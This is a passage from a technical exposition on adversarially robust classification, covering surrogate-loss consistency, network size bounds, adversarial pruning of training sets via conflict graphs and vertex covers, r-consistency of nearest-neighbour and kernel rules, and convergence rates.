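where s is 1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0, and φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)). The loss is consistent if the robust error approaches its minimum whenever this average approaches its own.

With an adversary, no convex loss φ is consistent for every distribution, although a negative slope at zero is enough for consistency without one. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives a counterexample in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius r. The score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. The adversary can always move a point to where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1 for every n, compared with 1/2 for a constant classifier. But the average loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches the minimum, φ(0), as n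 grows.

For inputs with a density, the usual convex losses are consistent exactly when the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. It is not unique in this sense in the earlier example where the label probability jumps from 1/4 to 3/4, so these losses are not consistent there. The best attack makes the two classes equally likely around the jump, so the best score there is zero. Tiny scores with alternating signs have almost the same loss but a higher robust error.

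Some non-convex losses, such as the ramp loss, avoid the problem. The ramp loss is 1 for negative t and falls linearly to 0 at some positive value of t. For any distribution, the excess robust error is at most twice the excess ramp loss.

If some classifier has a robust error of zero, minimizing a convex loss also minimizes the robust error. Every successful attack produces a loss of at least φ(0), so the robust error is at most the average loss divided by φ(0), and the average loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. With the logistic loss, for example, an average of 0.01 guarantees a robust error below 0.015, though training may not get the average that low on new data.

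### Model size

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how many parameters a neural network needs to be robust when the classes are separated by a gap g. If the perturbation radius r is below g/4, about Nd parameters are enough for robustness at N training points, where d is the input dimension and logarithmic factors are ignored. But robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a linear classifier separates the classes.

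The proof uses a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with neighbouring points at least g apart, and gives each grid point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is perfectly accurate. The adversary can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier has to determine each point's label from its position in the grid.

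There are so many possible labellings that networks of moderate size cannot represent most of them, even approximately. For some labelling, every network below a size of order g^(−(d−1)/6) has a robust error above a fixed constant. With g = 0.1 and d = 784, that size is about 10¹³⁰ parameters.

Li and colleagues suggest that real networks have low robust accuracy because of limits of this kind, rather than poor algorithms. The proof only weakly supports this. In the proof, the position of an unseen grid point gives no information about its label, so a learner would also need exponentially many examples, however large its network. The labels of natural images are presumably more regular.

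If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k instead of d. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST images to nearly ten dimensions.

*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that the number of parameters a network needs to fit the training data robustly depends on the ratio of the perturbation radius to the separation between differently labelled points. When this ratio is small, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary memorization, about √N for N training points. The number increases as the ratio grows.

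### Separated classes and pruning

Several of these problems disappear if the distance between classes exceeds 2r by some margin. Nearest neighbours then works even with a fixed k. In a large sample, a typical input has training points of its own class very close to it, and after the input moves a distance r, those points are still closer than any point of another class. Convex losses are also consistent, and there is no label noise to make the computation harder.

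Robust learning can still need extra data even when some linear classifier has a robust error of zero. For any learning method and any sample size n, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, construct such a problem in d dimensions where the method's expected robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same problem, a standard method that maximizes the distance from the boundary to the data has an ordinary error of order 1/n. To be robust, the learner has to place the boundary precisely, which requires enough examples close to it.

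If the data leave an additional margin m beyond r, there is a method with a robust error of order D²/(m²n), where D is the diameter of the input space. The number of dimensions no longer appears in this bound. The size of the additional margin can therefore matter more than whether the classes are separated at all.

Adversarial pruning mainly addresses label noise. It removes conflicting points, so an adversary can no longer easily exploit a stray label. The remaining points are a finite version of the separated regions that define the r-optimal classifier.

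Pruning cannot make up for a shortage of training data. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, any two examples almost certainly differ by far more than 2r = 0.5 in some feature, so there are no conflicts and pruning removes nothing. The CIFAR-10 training set also has no conflicts at the usual attack radius, so pruning leaves it unchanged. Conflicts therefore do not explain the gap there between networks' robust accuracy and the maximum possible, and pruning cannot close it.

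Pruning also doesn't make every class of classifiers easy to train. For example, two sets of points can be r-separated even if no linear classifier can divide them. Non-parametric methods suit pruned data better because they can follow a boundary of any shape and their size grows with the sample.

Pruning is fast with two classes but NP-hard with three or more. Wang and colleagues raise a different concern, that the largest separated subset can be unstable even in large samples. In the earlier six-point example, three subsets of four points tie for the largest, and one more point could determine which of them pruning keeps.

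## Adversarial pruning step by step

In adversarial pruning, Yang and colleagues use the training set's conflict graph to choose which points to delete. The method is unrelated to neural network pruning, which removes weights from a model rather than training examples.

### The algorithm

For two classes, the steps are:

1. Choose a metric and a perturbation radius r.
2. Join every two training points that have different labels and are at most 2r apart.
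3. Find a largest matching in the resulting graph.
4. Use the matching to find a smallest vertex cover.
5. Delete the points in the cover.
6. Train a non-parametric classifier on the points that remain.

The metric and radius should match the attacks we want to withstand. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, no two inputs are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so pruning with r = 0.5 or more leaves only one class.

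The first five steps don't involve the classifier, so we can prune once and train several classifiers on the same points. Adversarial training, by contrast, needs new attacks for each classifier.

Yang and colleagues again write "at least 2r" for the distance between classes, but their graph correctly joins points exactly 2r apart too. Their online summary, *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, mistakenly gives the separation as "at least r" in one place, although its graph also uses 2r.

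### The r-optimal problem on a sample

If we treat the n training examples as the whole distribution, as we did to compute the ceiling, the integral in the definition of the r-optimal classifier becomes a count:

$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_C}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{C}\#\{i : x_i\in S_j,\ y_i=j\}\quad\text{subject to } d(u,v)>2r \text{ for all } u\in S_j,\ v\in S_k,\ j\neq k.$$

Only training points add to this total, so the best regions correspond to a largest set of training examples without conflicts, and pruning keeps such a set.

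The r-optimal classifier must also predict the label of each kept point throughout its ball. A 1-nearest neighbour classifier trained on the pruned data does this because, as with r-separated distributions, any input within r of a kept point is more than r from every kept point with a different label, by the triangle inequality. The classifier is therefore r-optimal for the training sample.

At r = 0, two examples conflict only if they have the same input and different labels. With two classes, pruning then removes the examples with the less common label at each repeated input, just as the Bayes optimal classifier picks the likelier label at each point.

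Yang and colleagues expected the trained classifier to approximate the r-optimal classifier for the whole distribution if the sample was representative, but they did not prove it.

### The six-point example

In the earlier example, the negatives are at 0, 1 and 2.2, the positives are at 1.3, 3 and 4, and r = 0.5. Without pruning, 1-nearest neighbour changes its prediction at 1.15, 1.75 and 2.6. It classifies all six points correctly, but it is astute only on 0 and 4, because 1, 1.3, 2.2 and 3 are each less than 0.5 from a boundary.

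The smallest vertex covers contain two points, and there are three of them:

| Deleted | Kept negatives | Kept positives | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2.2 | 0 | 1.3, 3, 4 | 0.65 |
| 1.3 and 2.2 | 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 1.3 and 3 | 0, 1, 2.2 | 4 | 3.1 |

Each boundary is more than 0.5 from all four kept points, so each classifier reaches the maximum astuteness of 4/6. Each classifier gets both deleted points wrong. Pruning therefore raises astuteness on the sample from 2/6 to 4/6 and lowers accuracy from 6/6 to 4/6.

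Other classifiers can fail to reach the maximum astuteness even on perfectly pruned data. If we train 3-nearest neighbours on 0, 1.3, 3 and 4, every input has at least two positives among its three nearest neighbours. The classifier therefore always predicts positive, so it is astute on only three of the six points.

A decision tree can also fail by splitting too close to the data. Suppose the kept data are a negative at (0, 0) and a positive at (2, 0.1), which are 2 apart in ℓ∞. A tree can separate them by cutting the first feature at 1 or the second at 0.05. Ordinary training criteria score the two cuts equally, but if the tree cuts the second feature, an adversary needs to move an input by only 0.05 to change the prediction.

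### What the ties mean for new data

The three classifiers disagree on every input between 0.65 and 3.1, which is more than half the range of the data. All three score 4/6 on the sample, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them, but they can perform quite differently on new inputs.

For example, suppose the classes are equally likely, with negatives spread evenly from 0 to 2.2 and positives from 1.3 to 4. The boundaries at 0.65, 2 and 3.1 have astuteness 0.53, 0.62 and 0.57, respectively. The best threshold is 2.7, which has astuteness 0.65. Another distribution could reverse the order of these three boundaries.

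The points we delete can depend on an arbitrary detail of the program. The construction in the proof of König's theorem starts its walks at negatives without partners and deletes 1 and 2.2. If we start at positives without partners instead, it deletes 1.3 and 3. Swapping the names of the two classes therefore moves the boundary from 0.65 to 3.1.

Running the construction from both sides shows which choices are arbitrary. Any positive reached by a walk from the negatives is in every smallest cover, and any negative reached by such a walk is in none. The same holds with the classes swapped. Any point that neither set of walks reaches is in some smallest covers but not in others. In the example, every smallest pruning keeps 0 and 4, while each of the other four points is kept in some and removed in others.

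Adding one training example can also leave only one smallest cover, and the boundary then depends on which example we add. If we add a negative at 2.5, the only smallest cover is 1.3 and 3, and the boundary is at 3.25. If we add a positive at 1.8 instead, the only smallest cover is 1 and 2.2, and the boundary is at 0.65.

Yang and colleagues allow any largest separated subset. We could reasonably break ties by choosing the one with the widest gap between the kept classes. Here the gaps are 1.3, 2 and 1.8, so we would delete the points at 1.3 and 2.2 and put the boundary at 2. Raising r to 0.95 has the same effect, because no other pruning then works with only two deletions.

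A classifier can also abstain when the data do not favour either label. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, do this with the same kind of graph, for training sets that an attacker may have corrupted. Given a limit on the number of corrupted points, their learner finds the widest separation possible with each label for the new input, and abstains if the two widths are equal.

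We can apply the idea at a fixed r by counting how many training points we would have to delete for each label. If a new input at 2.5 is positive, we must delete the negative at 2.2, and one more deletion resolves the conflict between the points at 1 and 1.3. If it is negative, we must delete the points at 3 and 1.3. Both labels require two deletions, as they do for every input between 1 and 3. From 0 to 1 the negative label requires fewer deletions, and from 3 to 4 the positive label does. This approach is slower than an ordinary classifier because it has to update a matching for each new input.

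### Running time for two classes

To build the graph, we compare every negative with every positive. With 6,000 examples of each class, that means 36 million distances.

Yang and colleagues recommend the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for the matching. Its running time is at most proportional to m√n for n points and m conflicts. It works in phases, each taking time roughly proportional to m. Each phase finds a set of the shortest walks that can enlarge the matching, no two of which share a point, and uses them all at once.

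The shortest available walk gets longer with each phase, so after √n phases every remaining walk contains more than √n points. If the matching is still s edges short of the maximum, there are s such walks with no points in common. Together they contain more than s√n of the n points, so s is less than √n, and fewer than √n more phases are enough.

If the number of conflicts, m, is about the same as the number of points, n, the time grows as n^1.5. Yang and colleagues expect this when r is small, the data have many features and the classes are fairly well separated. If most pairs with opposite labels conflict, m is proportional to n² and the time grows as n^2.5. Blum and Saless point to a 2022 algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to m. With that algorithm, computing the distances can take longer than finding the matching.

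### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the smallest cover can be larger than the largest matching. If three points all conflict with one another, the largest matching has one edge, but every cover needs at least two points. Faster matching algorithms, such as the almost-linear-time one for general graphs in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), therefore do not solve the pruning problem.

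Blum and Saless prove that the problem is NP-hard by starting from graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges. Finding a smallest vertex cover is already NP-hard for these graphs. Except when the graph is four vertices all joined to one another, we can quickly colour its vertices with three colours so that neighbours have different colours.

The proof turns each vertex into a data point with one feature per edge, which is 1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 otherwise. The vertex's colour becomes the label. Two neighbouring vertices share one edge, so their points differ in four features, while other pairs differ in six. The ℓ2 distances are therefore 2 and about 2.45, so with r = 1.1 the conflict graph is exactly the original graph. A fast pruning algorithm would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem. The construction needs as many features as the graph has edges, so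 it does not show how hard pruning is for data with few features.

A greedy method is fast but can delete up to twice as many points as necessary. It picks any remaining conflict, deletes both points, and repeats until no conflicts are left. The conflicts it picks share no points, so every vertex cover must contain at least one point from each, while the greedy method deletes both. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (Kontorovich and Weiss, 2014) uses an approximation of this kind that runs in time proportional to n² to reduce ordinary classification error.

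In the six-point example, the greedy method might first pick the conflict between 1.3 and 2.2, which is the best possible choice. It might instead pick the conflict between 1 and 1.3, then the one between 2.2 and 3, leaving only 0 and 4. After any run, kept points with different labels are more than 2r apart. With only 0 and 4 left, 1-nearest neighbour puts the boundary at 2 and is astute on four of the six original points, but in general astuteness is guaranteed only on the kept points.

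Deleting twice as many points as necessary can leave no data at all. If the data consist entirely of separate conflicting pairs, the best pruning keeps half of the points and the greedy method keeps none. An easy fix is to go through the deleted points and restore each one that does not conflict with the points kept so far. In the example with only 0 and 4 left, this can restore 1 and 2.2, which gives a largest separated subset.

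The class labels also allow a better guarantee. We give each point a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers for every conflicting pair add up to at least 1, making the total over all points as small as possible. A standard result is that some best solution uses only 0, ½ and 1, and we can find it quickly. We then delete every point with the number 1. Among the points with ½, we keep those with the most common label and delete the rest.

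The kept points cannot conflict. A point with 0 conflicts only with points that have 1, and the kept points with ½ all have the same label. With C classes, we delete at most a share 1 − 1/C of the points with ½, while each of them adds ½ to the total. The total is no larger than the smallest vertex cover, so

$$\text{points deleted}\;\le\;\Big(2-\frac2C\Big)\times\text{size of the smallest vertex cover}.$$

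The factor is 4/3 for three classes and 1.8 for ten.

This does not contradict the known limits on approximating vertex cover, because those limits are for general graphs, whereas a conflict graph's vertices are already divided into a few classes with no edges inside them. Kontorovich and Weiss cite a proof that guaranteeing a factor below about 1.36 is NP-hard in general graphs. The Unique Games Conjecture extends this hardness to every factor below 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proof settled the conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*.

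### Conditions on the metric

The rule "at most 2r apart" is a substitute for the actual condition, that two perturbation balls overlap. The two are equivalent in any space with the midpoint property, such as a normed space. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that closed convex subsets of normed spaces also have this property, so the equivalence still holds when every feature is limited to between 0 and 1.

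In a space without midpoints, the 2r rule can delete points unnecessarily. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, distance is the number of bits that differ, and r = 1.5. The adversary can flip only one bit of each input, so it cannot turn two strings that differ in three bits into the same string. The rule still treats them as a conflict because their distance is 2r.

The remaining points are still safe, since the argument for 1-nearest neighbour used only the triangle inequality, but the classifier may fall short of the best possible astuteness. Joining points only when their balls overlap avoids this loss and works in any metric space. If x is in the ball of a kept point u, it is outside the balls of all kept points with other labels, so x is closer to u than to any of them.

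### Binary features and principal components

Any two different binary inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞. At radii below 0.5, the only conflicts are therefore between identical inputs with different labels, so pruning changes almost nothing. At r = 0.5, every negative example conflicts with every positive one, and pruning deletes an entire class.

If the adversary can use fractional values, it can make all inputs identical at r = 0.5, as with the greyscale images. Deleting a class is then the correct solution, but the problem is not a useful one to solve. If the features must stay binary, the adversary cannot change anything until r reaches 1, so deleting a class at r = 0.5 is a mistake.

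To address this, Yang and colleagues convert such data with principal component analysis (PCA) or a similar method before pruning. PCA replaces the original features with a smaller number of weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Yang and colleagues also reduced the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images from 784 pixels to 25 components.

This changes the adversary as well as the data, because the radius now limits the change to each component rather than to each pixel. If every pixel changes by up to ε, a component can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Each component's weights have a Euclidean length of 1, so with 784 pixels that sum can be as high as 28. A small change to every pixel can therefore move an image outside the ball used for pruning.

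The ball can also overstate what the adversary can do, because some combinations of components would require pixels darker than black or brighter than white. Changes to the image that leave all 25 components unchanged have no effect on the classifier, however large they are.

We can convert a guarantee for components into one for pixels if the classifier applies the same PCA to every input. Suppose a component's absolute weights add up to 20 and its values span 10 units before we rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.3 then corresponds to 3 units, and changing each pixel by up to 3/20 = 0.15 moves the component by at most 3 units. The smallest such pixel limit over all the components is a safe pixel radius. But a classifier that is optimal against changes to the components may not be optimal against changes to the pixels, and a radius of 0.3 for components is not comparable with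 the pixel radius of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 tests.

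## What pruning guarantees as the sample grows

In 2020 Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that, for nearest neighbours and many kernel rules, a classifier trained on pruned data approaches the r-optimal classifier as the sample grows without limit. Yang and colleagues had not proved this.

### r-consistency

Write ast*ᵣ for the highest astuteness that any classifier can reach at radius r. A learning method is r-consistent if, for every distribution, every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every γ between 0 and r, there is a sample size N with the following property. With N or more examples, the learned classifier f satisfies

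$$\mathrm{ast}_{r-\gamma}(f)\;\ge\;\mathrm{ast}^*_r-\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. N can depend on the distribution, so the definition does not give a sample size that works for all problems.

The slack γ is there because a finite sample may not locate the robust boundary exactly. Suppose the inputs lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, exactly 2r apart in ℓ2, with label 1 on the upper segment and label 0 on the lower one. Training points on the two segments are almost never directly opposite each other, so there are no conflicts and pruning removes nothing. The 1-nearest-neighbour boundary then wavers around the line midway between the segments.

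An adversary with radius r can move any input to this midline. Where the boundary runs above the midline, the inputs directly above are vulnerable, and likewise below. Near each point where the boundary crosses the midline, inputs on both sides are vulnerable. More data make the crossings more frequent and these stretches shorter in the same proportion, so their total share does not shrink to zero. Astuteness at r therefore stays below 1/2, which a constant classifier reaches. At any smaller radius the adversary cannot move inputs as far as the midline, and astuteness tends to 1.

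To withstand attacks of radius r, it therefore makes sense to prune at a slightly larger radius.

### Separated classes

The theory covers methods that classify by a weighted vote. To classify x, they give each training point xᵢ a non-negative weight wᵢ(x), and the weights add up to 1. The weights can depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. Nearest neighbours, kernel rules and histograms all have this form.

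For r-separated distributions, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that such a method is r-consistent if, for all 0 < a < b,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(X,a)}\ \sum_{i:\,d(x_i,x')>b} w_i(x')\Big]=0,$$

where X is a random input. In other words, wherever the adversary moves X within distance a, the training points more than b from the new position must have almost no total weight.

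To see why this is enough, take a = r − γ and b = r. Suppose an input x has label 1 and the adversary moves it to x′, at most r − γ away. All training points with label 0 are more than 2r from x, so they are more than r from x′. Their total weight at x′ is close to zero, so the weighted vote gives label 1.

The classical result for accuracy, Stone's theorem of 1977, requires that as the sample grows, the total weight on far-away training points shrinks to zero on average, the weight on any single point also shrinks to zero, and the weighted average of any non-negative function stays within a constant multiple of its ordinary average. Separated classes have no label noise to average out, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri need only the condition on far-away points, but it must hold at the worst position in a ball around X rather than only at X itself.

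For nearest neighbours, it is enough that k/n tends to zero, so even k = 1 works. Kernel rules work if the bandwidth h tends to zero and

$$\lim_{u\to\infty}\frac{K(cu)}{K(u)}=0\quad\text{for every } c>1.$$

The Gaussian kernel K(u) = exp(−u²) meets this condition. With h = 0.1, a training point at distance 1.1 has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times the weight of one at distance 0.9. With K(u) = 1/u², the ratio is 0.67 at every bandwidth, so many points from one class can outweigh a few slightly closer points from another.

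### Two methods that fail on separated data

A histogram can fail because some of its cells contain no data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri spread label 1 evenly over [0, 1/4) and label 0 evenly over (1/2, 1]. The classes are 0.25 apart, so some classifier has an astuteness of 1 at r = 0.1. The histogram keeps halving crowded cells, but [1/4, 1/2) contains no training points, so it stays whole and gets the default label, 0.

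An adversary can push any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into this cell. That is 40% of the label 1 inputs, so if the classes are equally likely, astuteness is

$$1-\tfrac12\times 0.4=0.8.$$

More data cannot raise this astuteness, although accuracy tends to 1. The slack γ helps little, since astuteness at radius 0.1 − γ is 0.8 + 2γ. The default label given to empty cells causes the failure. If every point in an empty cell instead took the label of the nearest occupied cell, the boundary would be at 0.375, which the adversary cannot reach from either class.

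The other counterexample is a kernel that stops decaying. A share 0.1 of the data sits at −1 with label 0, and the other 0.9 sits at 1 with label 1. The kernel is

$$K(u)=e^{-\min(|u|,\,0.2)^2},$$

which never falls below e^(−0.04), or 0.96. At −0.7, once h is small, both groups of training points are beyond the kernel's cut-off and have equal weight per point. The larger class wins, so an adversary with r = 0.3 can always change the prediction for inputs at −1. Astuteness is at most 0.9.

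By Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's own numbers, this kernel is not accurate, although they present it as accurate but not robust. At −1, the votes are 0.1 for label 0 and 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.86 for label 1, so the kernel rule misclassifies the whole rare class even without an attack.

On the same data, a classifier with the kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²) becomes accurate but not robust. As h shrinks, it classifies −1 correctly and its accuracy reaches 1. At distance s from −1 toward the other class, the ratio of the two votes approaches 0.1/s² to 0.9/(2 − s)², so the votes tie at s = 0.5. An adversary with r = 0.6 can therefore cause a misclassification of every input at −1, even though the classes are far enough apart for an astuteness of 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found the same pattern with a polynomial kernel in a 2021 simulation.

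### Overlapping classes

When the classes overlap, pruning makes the training set separated even though the distribution is not. Let m be the number of points kept. The condition for r-consistency is almost the same as before, but the average runs over the kept points instead of new random inputs:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sup_{x\in B(x_i,a)}\ \sum_{j:\,d(x_j,x)>b} w_j(x)\Big]=0.$$

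Pruning followed by k-nearest neighbours is r-consistent whenever k/n tends to zero, and pruning followed by a kernel rule is r-consistent under the same two conditions as before. The inputs must come from a totally bounded space, meaning that for any given radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space. Any bounded region of ordinary space qualifies.

When 10% of labels are wrong at random, the astuteness of plain 1-nearest neighbour tends to zero as the sample grows. After pruning, it tends to at least 0.9, the astuteness of a constant classifier.

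The proof has three steps.

1. The points in a large sample that the r-optimal classifier gets robustly right make up a share close to ast*ᵣ. They do not conflict with each other, so the largest separated subset is at least as big.
2. The trained classifier is astute at radius r − γ on nearly all kept points, by the argument for separated classes. Pruning always keeps at least half the sample, because deleting the rarer class would remove every conflict. So k/m also tends to zero.
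3. Cover nearly all of the distribution with a fixed number of small balls. If the classifier is astute at one training point, it is also astute at a slightly smaller radius throughout that point's small ball. Its performance therefore depends on which small balls it gets right for each label. There are finitely many possibilities, so in a large enough sample all of their frequencies are close to their true probabilities.

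The proof works for any largest separated subset, so astuteness approaches the optimum even when several subsets tie for largest. Such ties can make the choice of subset unstable, as Wang and colleagues warned, and the boundary may never converge as the sample grows.

Optimal classifiers can, however, differ in accuracy, as the thresholds in Frank's jump example do, and the theorem does not guarantee that pruning will produce one of the more accurate ones.

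### The half-moon simulation

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested these predictions on half-moons, a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents in the plane. They compared 1-nearest neighbour with a histogram as the training set grew. Their ℓ∞ attacks always find the nearest change of label, so the results are exact for the test points.

| Data | Pruning radius | Attack radius | 1-nearest neighbour | Histogram |
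|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The last two columns give the values that astuteness approached. Without noise, the histogram became less astute as the sample grew, because its cells shrank and empty cells with the default label appeared closer to the other class.

On the noisy distribution, pruned 1-nearest neighbour levels off at a higher astuteness than the histogram. This does not confirm that 0.8 is optimal, because Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not give the best possible astuteness for this distribution.

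### Trees, more classes and approximate pruning

The theorem does not apply to ordinary decision trees, which use the labels to choose their cuts. More data need not help the tree in the earlier example, which cuts too close to two training points. If all the data lie at those two points, the good and bad cuts remain tied however many examples we collect. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri have no result for random forests either.

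They also assume two classes and exact pruning, but neither restriction is essential for 1-nearest neighbour. This classifier is astute at the full radius r on every kept point with any number of classes, and the covering argument also works with more than two labels.

If an approximate method deletes at most β times as many points as necessary, the same reasoning shows that, with enough data, the robust error at r − γ is at most about β times the lowest possible robust error at r. The greedy method has β = 2, so if the best classifier has a robust error of 5% at r, greedy pruning guarantees at most about 10% at r − γ.

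### How many examples are enough

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give no rate of convergence, but their argument yields one for pruned 1-nearest neighbour. Divide the input space into s cells, each at most γ across. Each cell contains kept points with label 1, kept points with label 0, or no kept points, which allows at most 3^s patterns. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to all of them gives

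$$\mathrm{ast}_{r-\gamma}(f)\;\ge\;\mathrm{ast}^*_r-\sqrt{\frac{s\ln 3+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

This bound is weak in high dimensions because there are so many cells. If the inputs fill the unit square, with r = 0.1, γ = 0.02 and ℓ∞ distance, there are 2,500 cells, and about 590,000 examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, an astuteness within 0.05 of the optimum. In ten dimensions, the same guarantee takes more than 10¹⁹ examples. If we let γ shrink as the sample grows, γ and the loss of astuteness can both fall at a rate of n^(−1/(d+2)).

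The bound may be pessimistic, but high dimension does cause a problem. In the earlier example with 2,000 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions and coin-toss labels, pruning removes nothing until r is nearly 5. The nearest training points of the two classes are almost equally far from a typical new input. 1-nearest neighbour therefore has almost zero astuteness even at r = 1, while a constant classifier has astuteness 1/2. Cutting off the far tails, so that the inputs are bounded as the theorem requires, would not change this.

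### Rates from later work

Later papers prove rates for other methods or against other benchmarks. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues find the best rate that any learner can guarantee when the label probability η is smooth. They use β for its degree of smoothness, and assume that the share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t^α. The inputs fill a cube with a density bounded above and away from zero. If αβ is below 1 and η is equally smooth in every direction, the worst-case excess robust error is of order

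$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}\;+\;r^{\,\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

With β = 1 and α = 1/2, this is n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4) in one dimension. In ten dimensions the term in n becomes n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

The term in r does not shrink as the sample grows, because Zhang and colleagues measure the excess over the ordinary Bayes error, and that excess includes the loss that even the r-optimal classifier has. Their result therefore does not give a rate of convergence to the r-optimal classifier at a fixed radius.

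It shows how a learner should adapt to the adversary. When β = 1, the method averages over neighbourhoods whose width is at least of order √r, which is much wider than r when r is small. The method chooses the width by measuring robust error on held-out data, so it does not need the values of β or α.

A similar sum appears in regression, where the goal is to predict a number. In *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang (2024) find that the best rate is the usual rate plus the largest change a permitted perturbation can cause in the true function's value.

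An adversary that does not react to the learned classifier does much less damage. *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (2020) gives rates for nearest neighbours when the perturbations are random. In the notation above, the term in r becomes r^(β(1+α)). Ignoring constants, this is 0.001 when β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the worst-case adversary.

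*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* compares robust error with the lowest possible value, which is the benchmark that matters for pruning. It analyses the classifier that is optimal for the training sample, with any number of classes, and bounds its expected excess error by a constant times n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. But the theorem requires an attack cost that grows smoothly with distance, which rules out jumps in the lowest robust error like the one in Kim and Kwon's three-point example. The slack in r-consistency is another way to handle such jumps.

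When inputs lie on a line, a learner doesn't need slack. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that, for all classifiers that predict label 1 on at most k intervals, the robust error on a sample of n points is within order k/√n of the true robust error. If both classes have densities, some optimal classifier uses only intervals longer than 2r, so about 1/(4r) intervals per label are enough for inputs on [0, 1]. Among such classifiers, the one with the lowest robust error on the sample has a true robust error that approaches the optimum at a rate of about 1/(r√n).

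Learning with tolerance also allows slack in the radius, of size γr. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, justify this on the grounds that the exact radius is somewhat arbitrary anyway. For a class of VC dimension v, their better method needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\,v\,\log(1+1/\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, ignoring other logarithms, where d is the doubling dimension, a measure of how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) obtains a tolerance result that does not require a finite doubling dimension.

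Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, note that the pruning theorem already shows a kind of tolerance. For a simpler learner, they prove a bound similar to that of Ashtiani and colleagues, provided that every point lies in a ball of fixed size where the classifier assigns only one label. These bounds grow only linearly with dimension, but they depend on a finite VC dimension chosen in advance. Nearest-neighbour classifiers can become more complex with every training point, so the bounds do not apply to pruning.

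## Other rules for removing or relabelling training points

Deleting as few points as possible to separate the classes predates adversarial pruning. Researchers first did this to make nearest-neighbour classifiers more accurate on new data, without considering adversaries. Later rules delete different points, or keep the points and change labels.

### Compression for nearest neighbours

As the sample grows, the error of 1-nearest neighbour can settle at almost twice the Bayes optimal error. Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier*, prove that it reaches the Bayes optimal error if we first delete conflicting points. Their method closely follows one that Gottlieb and colleagues published in 2010:

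1. Pick a separation t.
2. Join every two training points that have different labels and are less than t apart, and delete a smallest vertex cover.
3. Score t by adding the share of points deleted to a penalty that falls as t grows.
4. Try every distance between two differently labelled points as t, and use the one with the lowest score.

For a given t, this is adversarial pruning with r = t/2, except that pairs exactly t apart do not conflict. The main difference is that the data determine t, whereas in adversarial pruning the adversary's reach determines r.

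In the earlier six-point example, we can reach a separation of 0.3 with no deletions, 0.8 with one and 2 with two. If the penalty is 0.1/t, the scores are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.38, so the method deletes one point. If the penalty is 0.4/t, it deletes two.

The penalty at any fixed t tends to zero as the sample grows, so the method can use smaller separations and fit finer detail. This improves accuracy but can destroy robustness. On the earlier oscillating distribution, the method's accuracy approaches the Bayes optimal 0.82, so its predictions must match the Bayes optimal classifier's almost everywhere, and its astuteness falls to 0. Pruning at a fixed r gives an astuteness of about 1/2.

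Separation also lets us compress the training set, which limits overfitting because the classifier then depends on only a few examples. If kept points with different labels are at least t apart, we can discard more of them as long as each discarded point has a remaining point less than t away. Any point that close must have the same label, so 1-nearest neighbour on the remaining points still classifies every discarded point correctly.

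*Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) describes a version that chooses a few representative points and gives each the majority label of the training points closest to it, without deleting any conflicting points. *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression* (2017) shows that a similar, efficient compression method reaches the Bayes optimal error for any number of classes if the space has finite dimension.

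### Protecting confident points

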